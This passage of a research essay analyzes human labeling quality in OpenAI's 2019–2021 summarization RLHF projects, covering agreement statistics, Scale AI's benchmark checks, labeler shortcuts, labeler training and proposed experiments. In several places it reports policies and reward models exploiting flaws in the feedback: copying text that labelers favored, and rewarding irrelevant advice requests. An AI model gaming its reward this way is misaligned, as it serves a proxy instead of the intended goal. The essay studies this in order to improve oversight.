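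$$A_{LL} = \mathbb{E}[m^2], \qquad A_{RR} = \mathbb{E}[n^2], \qquad A_{RL} = \mathbb{E}[mn]$$

for two labelers, two researchers, and one of each.

Now suppose that labelers want what the researchers want but make more random errors. Their average will lean the same way as the researchers' on every comparison, only less strongly. If it is always weaker by the same factor c, then m = cn, and

$$A_{RL} = c\,\mathbb{E}[n^2] = \sqrt{A_{LL}\,A_{RR}}$$

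By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, researcher–labeler agreement is lower than this if the labelers' average follows any other pattern. The square root is therefore the highest agreement the two groups could have, given how often each agrees with itself. The same result holds for four options, with the share of people choosing each option in place of m and n.

For sentiment in 2019, the expected chance-corrected score is the square root of 0.173 × 0.493, or 0.29. Converting back to a raw percentage gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.29, or 47%. The other rows work the same way. The last column divides the observed chance-corrected score by the expected one, so 1 means noise alone explains the disagreement.

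| Comparisons | Expected from noise alone | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 2019 | 47 ± 2% | 44 ± 5% | 0.87 ± 0.24 |
| Reddit summaries, 2019 | 52 ± 2% | 38 ± 5% | 0.47 ± 0.19 |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | 71 ± 2% | 78 ± 2% | 1.33 ± 0.17 |

Noise alone can explain the sentiment result. On the 2019 summaries, agreement was about 14 points lower than expected from noise alone. That gap is 2.6 standard errors, which chance would produce only about once in a hundred tries, so the labelers were probably judging summaries by a different standard from the researchers.

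Wong and colleagues give clearer examples of both patterns from a dataset of four million judgments of facial expressions, made by people in three cities. For "contentment", people agreed fairly well with others in their own city (0.45 in Mexico City and 0.64 in Kuala Lumpur), but agreement between the two cities was −0.03, no better than chance. People in the two cities had different ideas of what contentment looks like. For "awe", agreement was only 0.12 within Mexico City and within Budapest, and 0.08 between them. The ratio is 0.69, so people in these two cities saw awe in much the same way but were very inconsistent about it.

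The 2019 summaries fall between these cases. Two authors agreed with each other 61% of the time, while an author and a labeler agreed 38% of the time, a difference of 23 points. If the labelers had shared the authors' standard, their extra noise would have lowered agreement by about 9 points. The other 14 or so come from the difference in standard. On sentiment, noise accounts for about 15 of the 18 points. The sentiment labels were noisier than the summary labels, but 5,000 of them were enough to train a policy that labelers liked.

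### How far to trust the test

The conclusion about the 2019 summaries depends on which version of the paper's figures is right, and it reverses if the table swaps the labeler–labeler and author–labeler rows. Noise would then predict 47% agreement on summaries, close to the observed 46%, while agreement on sentiment would be 38%, below the expected 52%. That would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of where the disagreement was.

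Small samples are another problem. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, points out that earlier estimates of the uncertainty in Spearman's correction treated the reliabilities as known exactly. Here they come from about a hundred queries, so the error bars above include the uncertainty in all three agreement rates. The error bars assume the three rates are independent, which isn't quite right because two of them use the same authors' picks.

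*Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends correcting only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by their upper confidence bounds to avoid overcorrecting. OpenAI's figures meet the first condition, since the lowest within-group score is more than six standard errors above zero. But in this test, upper bounds would make the two groups look further apart, so lower bounds are more cautious. If both within-group rates for the 2019 summaries were two standard errors lower, the rate expected from noise alone would be 46%. The observed 38% would still be below that, but by less than two standard errors.

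The test also assumes that labelers' errors are spread evenly across posts. Rushed labelers might well read the short posts carefully and guess on the long ones. If they did this, the authors were equally careful with both, and half the posts were long, we would expect about 44% agreement between authors and labelers from the same within-group figures, and 38 ± 5% would no longer be surprising. The published figures can't rule this out, so the case for a different standard also rests on the labelers' strong preference for copied text over the reference summaries.

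We also can't tell from the test what standard the labelers used. All 100 queries used summaries from plain GPT-2, which copied only about 4% of its sentences, so many of the queries can't have included a copied sentence. If the labelers were using a different standard on those queries, it involved more than copying, and they were using it from the start, before the policy had learned to exploit it.

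The 2020 ratio is above 1, which should be impossible if all three rates describe the same comparisons and the same groups of people. Spearman's correction does sometimes give values above 1, as Wong and colleagues note, and sampling error is the usual explanation. But the 2020 ratio is 2.3 standard errors above 1, so the three rates may also come from somewhat different comparisons. For example, researchers may have checked each other's judgments mainly on difficult cases, or compared their own judgments mostly with those of their best labelers.

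Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time and with researchers 73 ± 3% of the time. There is no matching figure for agreement between two researchers, but if that figure was between 73% and 80%, and noise was the only cause of disagreement, researchers and labelers would agree 72% to 76% of the time. The observed rate is in that range, so there is still no sign that labelers applied a different standard from researchers. But OpenAI had trained these labelers to agree with its researchers and kept those who did, so the high agreement is partly a result of selection. Comparing the two groups also would not reveal any bias they shared.

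The test can't be extended to InstructGPT, because the agreement rates published for that project compare labelers only with each other.

### Did the 2020 labelers favor copying?

Stiennon and colleagues also checked more directly whether people preferred summaries that copied more from the post. They measured copying by finding the longest series of word pairs that a summary shares with the post, in the same order but not necessarily side by side, and dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. They then counted how often people preferred whichever of two summaries scored higher, and did the same for length, ROUGE, and their reward models' scores. These figures are for the 1.3B imitation model's summaries, and 50% would mean no relationship.

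| Summary that scores higher on | Researchers preferred it | Labelers preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 62.3 ± 4.1% | 58.0 ± 1.2% |
| Length | 55.5 ± 4.3% | 54.4 ± 1.3% |
| ROUGE | 59.1 ± 4.2% | 57.7 ± 1.3% |
| 6.7B reward model | 78.0 ± 3.9% | 70.8 ± 1.8% |

Labelers favored copied text no more than the researchers did, and perhaps a little less. Part of that difference is noise, since people who make more random errors score closer to 50% on any measure. Dividing each group's chance-corrected figure by the square root of its agreement with itself removes this effect and gives 0.26 for labelers and 0.36 ± 0.12 for researchers. There is still no sign that labelers particularly favored copied text.

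The researchers also preferred the summary with more copied wording, 62% of the time, presumably because a summary that sticks to the post's wording is less likely to get things wrong. Some preference for copying was part of the standard OpenAI wanted. The problem in 2019 was that the labelers' preference was much stronger.

The labelers' preference for copying was weaker still on other summaries. They preferred the summary that copied more 56.4% of the time for the 6.7B imitation model and 52.7 ± 2.1% of the time for the 6.7B policy trained on comparisons. On news articles, where the 2019 policy had copied nearly everything, the figure was 49.6 ± 1.4%, which amounts to no preference.

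This check is imperfect because it counts shared word pairs, so an accurate paraphrase that reuses a few of the post's phrases counts as partly copied. The 1.3B imitation model's summaries scored about 49% on this measure, and two summaries from the same model usually differ only moderately. Labelers may therefore rarely have had to choose between a block of copied sentences and a good summary in new words, the choice on which the 2019 labelers and researchers had disagreed.

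The reward model's figures are better evidence. The model was trained on the labelers' choices, but it predicted the researchers' choices at least as well, agreeing with the researchers 78% of the time and with the labelers 71%. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, shows the same pattern, at 72% and 66%. If the labelers had been using a different standard from the researchers, a model trained on the labelers' choices should have agreed more with the labelers. Each gap is only about one and a half standard errors, but both are in the direction we'd expect if the labelers applied the researchers' standard less consistently and the reward model averaged out much of the noise.

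## How labelers were checked in 2019 and trained from 2020

In 2019 OpenAI had Scale AI, a data-labeling company, manage its labelers. OpenAI's software sent Scale a text with four summaries, and Scale returned the number of the summary a labeler had picked. Scale chose the labelers, taught them the task from OpenAI's instructions and examples, and decided whose work to accept. In 2020 OpenAI took over most of this.

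### Scale AI's benchmark system

Scale AI usually had several people work on each item, one after another or in parallel, and graded each person against the final answer. It also held finished batches for a while so that it could redo items from people whose work turned out to be poor. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) explains why it could do neither for OpenAI. The model was training while the labelers worked, and OpenAI wanted about 5,000 labels an hour, each within 30 minutes, so Scale had to return every label as soon as one person had looked at the item.

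Since Scale had no time to check each label, it tested the labelers on items whose answers it already had:

1. Scale taught the task to a small group of its most trusted labelers.
2. Several of them labeled the same items, each a text with four outputs from plain GPT-2. When nearly all of them picked the same output, Scale kept the item as a benchmark, with that output as the right answer.
3. Once it had enough benchmarks, Scale opened the project to its wider pool of freelancers and mixed the benchmarks in with the new items.
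4. Software used each freelancer's benchmark results to estimate how reliable that person was, and Scale removed those who did badly.

At first, Scale gave every labeler benchmarks at the same fixed rate, so it was slow to notice when someone's work got worse. It then began sending more benchmarks to labelers whose results had started to slip.

OpenAI's count of 60,000 comparisons excludes answers to benchmarks and the discarded work of people Scale removed. Ziegler and colleagues say these uncounted labels could easily outnumber the ones used in a short training run, though their number was modest on the team's longer runs.

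Benchmarks are good at catching people who guess. Suppose that an honest labeler gets 70% of them right and a guesser gets 25%. After about 11 benchmarks, on average, a guesser's answers are a hundred times as likely to have come from guessing as from honest work. But if someone has a shortcut that gets 65% right, it takes about 800 benchmarks to be equally sure. (These success rates are only for illustration, as Scale didn't publish the real ones.)

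### Shortcuts that pass the test

Scale ran into such a shortcut on another of OpenAI's 2019 tasks, in which labelers picked the most vividly descriptive of four ways to continue a story. An audit showed that quality had dropped, and labelers were spending less time on each item. The most descriptive continuation was usually the longest, so labelers could always pick the longest and still pass. Scale notes that this paid far better than working honestly, which suggests that Scale paid labelers by the item. It solved the problem by adding benchmarks in which the longest continuation was the wrong answer and weighting them more heavily.

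OpenAI's earlier 1-to-10 ratings had a similar weakness. If most good ratings were 7s and 8s, labelers could get past the filter with simple strategies, presumably including always answering 7.

Scale could correct the shortcut of choosing the longest option because its auditors noticed it and could find items where that option was clearly wrong. A preference for copied sentences would have been harder to catch, because the right answer to a summary benchmark was whatever the trusted labelers agreed on, not what the researchers would have chosen. If the trusted labelers also preferred copied text, a freelancer who looked for copying would get good marks.

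Scale's one check against the researchers' own choices was to have workers relabel a small sample of items that OpenAI's researchers had labeled, with an alert if the results were worse than it wanted. Scale describes this as a daily routine, while Ziegler and colleagues say that Scale compared labels with theirs "sometimes". Neither Scale nor Ziegler and colleagues say whether the sample included summaries or what result would have triggered the alert. A threshold would have been hard to choose, since even two of the researchers agreed on only 61% of Reddit summaries. A threshold based on the labelers' usual results would also have missed a difference between labelers and researchers that was there from the start.

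Scale's other alerts flagged unusual changes in how often labelers agreed with each other, how many items they finished and how long they took. Labelers who use the same shortcut agree more often, and if they use it from the first day, their speed doesn't change.

Keeping only items on which the trusted labelers agreed also made the benchmarks easier than the real work. Scale AI accepted this because it wanted to remove dishonest and unqualified people while leaving room for honest differences in taste. But as a result, Scale rarely tested labelers on difficult choices, such as whether to prefer a dull, accurate summary or a better one with a small mistake.

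### Benchmarks that labelers could recognize

The benchmarks came from plain GPT-2. At the start of training the real items did too, so the freelance labelers couldn't tell them apart. As the policy changed, the real items began to look different, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that labelers could then have recognized the benchmarks. The difference became very large for news summaries, because plain GPT-2 had rarely copied whole sentences, while the final policy's summaries consisted almost entirely of copied sentences. A labeler who saw four such summaries could be fairly sure that the item was not a benchmark.

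This could have hidden the copying shortcut even if nobody was trying to cheat. On many benchmarks, none of the four summaries contained a copied sentence, so labelers had to judge them some other way, while on items from the later policy they could just look for copying. A labeler who took the shortcut whenever they could would have kept a good benchmark score while doing worse on the real items. Neither company published benchmark scores over time, so we can't tell whether this happened.

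### From online to batched collection

OpenAI had a good reason to want labels quickly, because a reward model trained only on summaries from GPT-2 before fine-tuning may be inaccurate once the policy's summaries change. With online collection, labelers kept judging the latest policy's summaries, and OpenAI trained the reward model on their choices.

Before the policy wrote its nth training summary, OpenAI's software required this many labels:

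$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^2\right]$$

Here N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, N is the total for the run, and M is the total number of training summaries, two million. Halfway through, the part in square brackets is 0.75, so three quarters of the labels due during training must already have arrived. The software kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with Scale and paused training whenever labels fell behind, so slow labeling delayed the whole experiment.

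Scale AI's labelers could produce 2,500 labels in half an hour at the rate OpenAI wanted. Scale says its benchmarks let it guarantee that no labels came from people below its quality threshold. But a labeler whose work has just got worse stays above the threshold until enough bad results come in. Ziegler and colleagues write that some of a poor labeler's labels might already have gone into the reward model by the time Scale identified that person. OpenAI often discovered drops in quality only after a training run had ended, sometimes long after. Removing the bad labels then could improve the next reward model, but OpenAI had already trained the policy on the old one.

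The online system was also hard to build and repair. It collected labels, trained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time, and a bug in any part broke the rest. To find a bug, the researchers often had to switch to offline collection, which used only labels on outputs from plain GPT-2, and then switch back.

The labelers did prefer the online policy's summaries to the offline policy's, choosing them 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). The two methods did equally well at continuing stories in a set style. But these labelers were judging policies trained on their own group's preferences, and results varied a lot between training runs. OpenAI had also collected the offline labels under the same half-hour deadline, because it expected to need online collection. The experiment therefore didn't test whether slower, better-checked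 labels could make up for the loss of fresh samples.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection as a compromise. Labelers would judge a large batch of summaries, and the researchers would train a reward model on their judgments and keep it fixed while training the policy. The next batch would include the new policy's summaries. Stiennon and colleagues used this method throughout, training four generations of reward model on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons. In 2019 the team had fitted the reward model 20 times in a single online run.

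Collecting labels in batches gave researchers time to find bad work before they trained on it. In a LessWrong discussion of OpenAI's 2020 post, Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, pointed out that they could also analyze a large batch as a whole. But batching also meant that fewer labels covered the newest policies. In the final 2020 training set, only about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. About half of the others compared an imitation model's summary with the reference summary, and the rest compared two summaries by imitation models. In some cases, a reward model had picked the imitation model's summary as the best of several.

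### Training the 2020 labelers

Stiennon and colleagues made their procedures stricter as the project went on, so the earliest labels may not have gone through all the checks described here.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers to do the same and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. After discussing a comparison with each other, researchers agreed about 95% of the time. The team could then test labelers against its own judgments, whereas Scale had used agreement among its trusted labelers. A preference that all the labelers shared could now show up as disagreement with the researchers.

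OpenAI then hired about 80 contractors through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The reasons were important because someone who sees only the right answers can learn a rule like "choose the longest", which works most of the time. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. This screening took place before the main batches, so it also kept some bad labels out of the model's training data.

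OpenAI paid labelers by the hour. If Scale did pay by the item in 2019, this change removed the main reason to rush, but labelers were still under some time pressure because they had to meet the minimum speed.

In the main batches, labelers read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant before they saw the post. The team called these notes "naive interpretations". A vague summary often seems clear to someone who has just read the post, because they fill in the gaps without noticing. The notes showed where a summary would confuse someone who hadn't seen the post. Writing them probably also made the copying shortcut less useful, because labelers had to think about a summary before they could check it against the post.

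Labelers then compared the two summaries on the nine-point confidence scale. People used this scale differently, as with the 1-to-10 ratings in 2019, so the researchers worked out a confidence threshold for each labeler. The researchers expected a labeler's choices above that threshold to match their own 80% of the time. They used only those choices when testing reward models to decide which to keep.

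About 10–20% of each labeler's items came from a shared pool that other labelers also judged. In 2019, OpenAI had analyzed its shared items only after labeling ended. In 2020, the team used the shared items during the project as a rough measure of quality, and could show labelers where they had disagreed to help them improve.

Comparing labelers on shared items can't reveal a bias they all have, so the researchers also judged some comparisons themselves and measured how often each labeler agreed with their judgments. These checks included pairs of summaries from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so labelers could no longer recognize a test by its outdated summaries, as they could in 2019. The team kept good labelers for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

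Labelers could discuss difficult comparisons and ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers also held office hours and sometimes went over disagreements in one-to-one video calls. In 2019, after the sign error that produced explicit stories overnight, Ziegler and colleagues wished for something like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which lets any worker stop production. The 2020 labelers could at least use these channels to report that something looked wrong.

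The team also built its own labeling website, where labelers could explain a choice or object to a question. As in 2019, labelers preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries of news articles. The 2019 researchers could only guess why, but Stiennon and colleagues read the labelers' explanations for the most lopsided cases and found that the reasons made sense.

The last check was for drift. Labelers' standards can change as they gain experience or as new people join, and this is hard to see when the policy is also improving. So most batches included some comparisons between an imitation model's summaries and reference summaries. If labelers' preference between the two shifted, their standards had probably changed. The preference stayed about the same throughout, which suggests that standards didn't drift, but this check can't detect a bias that was there from the beginning.

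None of these methods was new. In the same discussion of OpenAI's 2020 post, the commenter nostalgebraist wrote that anyone with labeling experience already knew the value of clear guidelines and close contact with labelers. Other researchers used cheap crowdsourcing because they lacked the time or money for anything better.

OpenAI's approach was expensive. The training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and a lot of the researchers' time. Stiennon and colleagues don't give an exact number, but the later book project allows a rough estimate. Labelers on that project needed about two and a half minutes to read a passage slightly longer than the longest Reddit posts used in 2020, and another minute and a half to compare two summaries. At four minutes each, the 2020 comparisons would have taken about 4,300 hours, not counting the naive interpretations. Because of the cost, the team never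 tested whether it could have got equally good summaries by paying labelers to write examples for the model to imitate.

### What makes a good summary

The 2020 instructions listed six questions about a summary, with the most important first. The right-hand column shows the closest instruction from 2019.

| 2020 question | Closest 2019 instruction |
|---|---|
| Essence: does it represent the post well? | It is useful and a good summary in general |
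| Clarity: is it easy to read, with its ideas clearly expressed? | It makes sense on its own |
| Accuracy: does it contain the same information as the post? | It states the important points accurately and adds nothing |
| Purpose: does it serve the same purpose as the post? | None |
| Concision: is it short and to the point? | None |
| Style: is it in the same style as the post? | None |

The new list doesn't mention copying either, and copying could help a summary on the question about style. But the test was harder for copied sentences, because accuracy, their main strength, now came third, after essence and clarity. Many Reddit posts tell a long story and then ask for advice, so a summary made of the opening sentences might be accurate and still fail the question about purpose because it left out the request for advice.

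According to the instructions, there were no firm rules for weighing one quality against another, and labelers would learn this "through practice and feedback". Labelers therefore had to learn part of the standard from the researchers' choices and explanations. They also got a glossary of Reddit slang, a worked comparison and some sample naive interpretations.

For some evaluations, labelers instead gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The rules for these scores were more definite. For example, a summary with any detail that wasn't in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. For news articles, the team told labelers to care less about smooth sentences, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

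A comparison based on a post about wedding dress shopping shows why a list of criteria was not enough. The woman who wrote the post is going to look at dresses that Friday with her future mother-in-law. Her own mother left when she was 14. She is afraid that trying on dresses will make her cry about not having a mother, and that this will offend her mother-in-law. She is also having trouble getting her bridal party together.

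Summary A says she is unsure whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. Summary B says only that she thinks she will "turn into a blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues call A inaccurate because she never says she is unsure about trying on dresses. They call B entirely accurate but say it misses the essence of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B.

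A adds information, the only fault named in the 2019 Reddit instructions, while B leaves out important points. The 2020 list ranks essence above accuracy, which favors A, but it gives no threshold for how serious a mistake must be before accuracy matters more. The naive interpretations would help show what is wrong with B, since someone who reads only B wouldn't know it is about a wedding. They wouldn't reveal the mistake in A, because A is easy to understand even though it is slightly false.

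Two of these seven labelers picked at random would agree 43% of the time. The team usually collected one label per comparison, so an item like this would enter the training data as a win for A or for B depending on which labeler got it. The researchers chose this example from ten on which labelers were split because it clearly shows the conflict between accuracy and coverage.

Another randomly picked comparison also needs careful reading. A dog owner writes that fleas have become resistant to everything except a drug called Comfortis, and asks whether it is safe. One summary wrongly lists Comfortis among the products that fleas resist. The other is closer, saying that nothing has worked and that Comfortis isn't a long-term solution, but it leaves out the worry about safety. A labeler who only skims the post could easily miss both problems.

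### Book summaries in 2021

For the book project, Wu and colleagues used a similar training process and many of the same labelers. Of the 42 they thank by name, 18 also appear in the 2020 paper's acknowledgments. The labelers were all fluent in English, and OpenAI again paid them by the hour.

The main criteria were coverage, accuracy and coherence. For summaries of longer stretches of a book, labelers also considered abstraction, which meant describing larger themes and developments where possible instead of listing events. Abstraction was the first written criterion to count fairly directly against copying, since a single sentence from a novel rarely describes a whole storyline.

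The team also added a rule to counter the 2020 labelers' preference for longer summaries. Labelers had to judge each summary by how well it used its own length, so a 100-token summary could be rated above a 200-token one if it used its space better (a token is a word or part of a word). Wu and colleagues found that length then had no significant effect on how labelers judged quality. The task and the length limits had also changed, so the rule may not be the only reason. Still, the result suggests that researchers can correct a shared bias with a clear instruction once they know about it.

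Labelers compared up to three pairs of summaries for each passage, so that they had to read the passage only once. Each comparison took about 1.8 minutes on average, including its share of the reading time.

The team often had a second labeler give detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first labeler could respond. Scale had dropped this kind of checking in 2019 because it took too long. The response matters because the reviewer may have misread the passage, or both labelers may have a reasonable case. Researchers can also learn from the exchange where their instructions are unclear.

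Above the lowest level of the book, labelers worked from summaries of shorter passages, and they could also send feedback on any of these that other people had written. Wu and colleagues found that labelers agreed with each other less often when they rated the input summaries as less coherent.

The team didn't report how often a second labeler's feedback changed a judgment. Reviewers can catch carelessness and misreadings, but a reviewer with the same training as the labeler may share the labeler's bias. The researchers and labelers were in frequent contact on Slack, where they could give each other feedback.

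## Whether trained labelers produced better summaries

In the 2020 project, labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate reference summaries, beat the references 43% of the time. If labelers choose as the two-way loss assumes, the small policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the large imitation model. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat the references about 70% of the time.

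We can't tell from these win rates alone whether training the labelers helped. The 2019 copying policy had beaten the references on far more Reddit posts, 96%, because its judges liked copying. The 2020 judges also came from the group that had labeled the training data. Stiennon and colleagues compared policies trained on labelers' choices with models trained without them, but they had no policy trained on the choices of untrained labelers. We therefore need to look at what the labelers rewarded and what else had changed since 2019.

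### What improved in 2020

Labelers also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained on comparisons scored higher than the imitation models on all four, with the largest gap in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries, compared with 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size and 23% of the reference summaries.

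The policies also wrote longer summaries, and labelers tended to like those. To separate length from quality, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model to the labelers' choices that can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

where s is a quality score for the source of each summary, ℓ is the summary's length, and γ measures how much labelers favor length. When the two lengths are equal, the last term disappears. With this correction, the 6.7B policy still beat the references about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model. The correction may be too harsh, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, which is a real advantage.

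Some of the extra length came from the reward model's mistakes rather than the labelers' taste. The team had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then asked other labelers to compare the edited and original versions. These labelers preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. The 6.7B reward model matched them on the longer edits but preferred the shorter ones only 66% of the time.

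### Copying on Reddit posts

The figures below use the 2020 team's word-pair measure of copying, so they can't be compared with the 2019 figures for whole sentences.

| Model | Overlap with Reddit posts | Overlap with news articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B imitation model | 49.0% | 59.5% |
| 1.3B policy trained on comparisons | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 6.7B imitation model | 48.9% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B policy trained on comparisons | 46.0% | 51.2% |

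All four models learned from Reddit posts only. Training on the labelers' choices made the 6.7B model copy a little less and the 1.3B model copy a little more. The 1.3B model is closer in size to the 2019 model, so trained labelers may still push a small model toward copying. Small models make more mistakes when they paraphrase, which gives even careful labelers a reason to prefer copied text.

How labelers rated purely copied summaries is better evidence about their standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that such summaries did poorly on Reddit posts. They published the averages as a chart, but they also printed the scores for three sample posts:

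| Summary | Overall | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two sentences of the post | 3, 1, 2 | 7, 7, 7 | 4, 1, 1 |
| Title of the post | 2, 2, 6 | 7, 7, 7 | 3, 2, 6 |
| Reference summary | 6, 6, 7 | 7, 4, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |
| 6.7B imitation model | 3, 2, 7 | 5, 7, 7 | 3, 2, 7 |
| 6.7B policy trained on comparisons | 5, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | 6, 7, 7 |

In the second post, a young man asks whether the girl he has been taking out is his girlfriend. One summary copied the post's first two sentences, which establish only that they know each other from school and have gone out for food. Labelers gave it full marks for accuracy and the lowest possible overall score. The reference summary got 4 for accuracy but 6 overall, because it included his question. A labeler who followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it" would have preferred the copied sentences.

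Three posts are a very small sample, but the reward models, which were trained on the labelers' choices, gave similar results. The 1.3B model scored the reference higher than the first two sentences of the post 71% of the time, and the 6.7B model did so 74% of the time. Against the first three sentences (lead-3), the figures were 63% and 56%. In 2019, labelers had preferred lead-3 to the reference on 97% of Reddit posts.

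The reward models had also learned to check accuracy without relying on copying. When the team swapped people's roles in a summary, so that the wrong person did or said something, the 1.3B reward model scored the original higher 93% of the time and the 6.7B model 97%. Mixed-up names were among the most common faults in the 2019 paraphrases. The 2019 policy had mostly learned to avoid paraphrasing, but a policy that loses reward for such mistakes can learn to paraphrase correctly.

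The reward models also learned a shortcut under the new standard, sometimes favoring summaries that asked for advice even when the post didn't. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and labelers wanted summaries to keep the request. The team took posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The 1.3B reward model preferred the version with the irrelevant question about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7B model did so only a quarter of the time.

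### The second look at lead-3

On news articles, the trained labelers still preferred lead-3 to the references, giving lead-3 an average score of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. The lead-3 summaries were 50% longer than the references. Stiennon and colleagues estimated lead-3's length-adjusted score at 5.68, so length accounted for most of the gap.

In 20 of 143 cases, labelers scored lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference summary. The researchers found fault with the references in these cases and thought the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

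Leaving out those 20 cases would raise the references' relative score by about half a point. But that figure overstates how much a few bad references matter, because labelers preferred the reference by a similar margin in 7 other cases. Assuming the 143 cases had the same average gap as the full set, lead-3 stays ahead by about 0.4 points when both groups are left out, so the labelers' preference for it was fairly general.

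Experts agree with them. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, had three people who had written about summarization rate news summaries from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Lead-3 | Reference summaries | Plain GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.16 | 3.26 | 3.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 4.98 | 4.47 | 3.40 |
| Fluency | 4.94 | 4.79 | 3.97 |
| Relevance | 4.14 | 3.77 | 3.30 |

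The references contained leftover text from the news sites, such as invitations to click through to other stories, and many were bullet points run together. The GPT-2 summaries came from OpenAI's 2019 project, before any training on comparisons. Since the experts rated these summaries far below lead-3 for consistency, an expert in the 2019 labelers' place would often have chosen copied text too.

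Ziegler and colleagues took the 2019 labelers' preference for lead-3 and the copying policy over the reference summaries as a sign that the labelers were using a different notion of quality. On news, trained labelers and experts also prefer lead-3 to the references, which removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the 2019 labelers judged news summaries badly.

The case against the 2019 labelers is stronger on Reddit posts, although the references there had improved by 2020. After screening the posts, Stiennon and colleagues kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens and dropped some others, such as those that began with "Edit". These filters removed more than half of the remaining references. The reward model scored the removed references a little over 0.5 lower on average, which makes labelers' odds of preferring them about 1.6 times lower. Correcting for a difference of that size would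 have lowered lead-3's 97% win rate in 2019 only to about 95%. So worse references can't explain why the 2019 labelers liked copied Reddit summaries so much. The low agreement between researchers and labelers on Reddit summaries also remains unexplained.

### What else changed

The ratings of copied Reddit summaries suggest that the 2020 labels were better. But better labels may not be the main reason the policies improved, because the team changed many other things at the same time.

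| | 2019 | 2020 | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Larger models make fewer mistakes when they paraphrase |
| Starting point | Plain GPT-2 in the main runs | A model trained to imitate references | The policy starts out paraphrasing, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that style |
| Collection | Online, with a half-hour deadline | Large batches | Researchers have time to find bad labels |
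| Options per comparison | Four | Two | Each choice is easier but carries less information |
| Length of summaries | 55–75 tokens | Up to 48 tokens | Whole sentences use up the space sooner |
| Training texts | Reddit posts or news | Reddit posts | Copying works better on news |
| Network for estimating future reward | Shared with the policy | Separate | Separate networks reached a higher reward in a direct test |
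| Final sampling | Some randomness | Always the likeliest next token | Less randomness gave better summaries in 2020 |

Starting from an imitation model could alone explain the drop in copying, even if the labelers were no better. One of the policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 also started from an imitation model, and it copied 6% of its sentences on Reddit and 30% on news, compared with 71% and 98% for the main policies. The same labeling operation supplied the comparisons for both, using the same instructions.

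Those labelers still preferred copied text, and this policy didn't move far toward that preference. They favored the main copying policy over it, and they also preferred lead-3 to it 75% of the time on Reddit and 85% on news.

On Reddit, the imitation model and plain GPT-2 copied at nearly the same low rate, so a lower starting rate doesn't explain why the policy trained from the imitation model copied less. If training had multiplied its odds of copying as much as in the main run, its rate would have risen from 3.1% to about 67%, but it reached only 6%. Perhaps plain GPT-2 tends to keep copying once it has started a sentence from the source, while a model that has learned from human summaries tends to stop partway. Results varied considerably between training runs, and the team could do only a few, but a gap this wide on both datasets is unlikely to be luck.

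Every 2020 policy started from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, so we would expect it to copy few whole sentences even if its labelers had favored copying as much as the 2019 labelers did. The drop in copying between 2019 and 2020 is therefore weak evidence that labeler training improved the summaries.

Starting from an imitation model doesn't explain why the later summaries were good. The 2019 policy that started from one also paraphrased, but most of its Reddit summaries were inaccurate. A larger model probably helped a lot. Better labels may have helped too, since a reward model can only learn to penalize a subtle mistake if labelers notice it. The published results don't show how much each contributed.

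### The experiment that would settle it

OpenAI trained and selected its labelers at the same time. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would need to keep everything else the same. They could hire labelers from one pool and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would get only written instructions. The second would also get feedback and explanations from the researchers. The third would get the same instructions, feedback and explanations, but the researchers would then dismiss those who still disagreed with them. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of training, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of selection.

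All three groups would judge the same pairs of summaries. The researchers would then train a reward model and a policy on each group's labels, using the same starting model and settings. Judges outside the three groups would compare the policies' summaries without knowing which policy wrote each one. Repeating the experiment from both plain and imitation models would show whether labeler training matters more when the starting model doesn't already discourage copying.

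A thousand comparisons would measure each win rate to within about 1.6 percentage points (one standard error), so judging the policies would take fairly little work. Training them would take more, because each group would need several runs to average out the differences between runs. In 2020, one reinforcement learning run for the 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days (one graphics processor working for 320 days). Three runs for each of three groups would take nearly 2,900 GPU-days.

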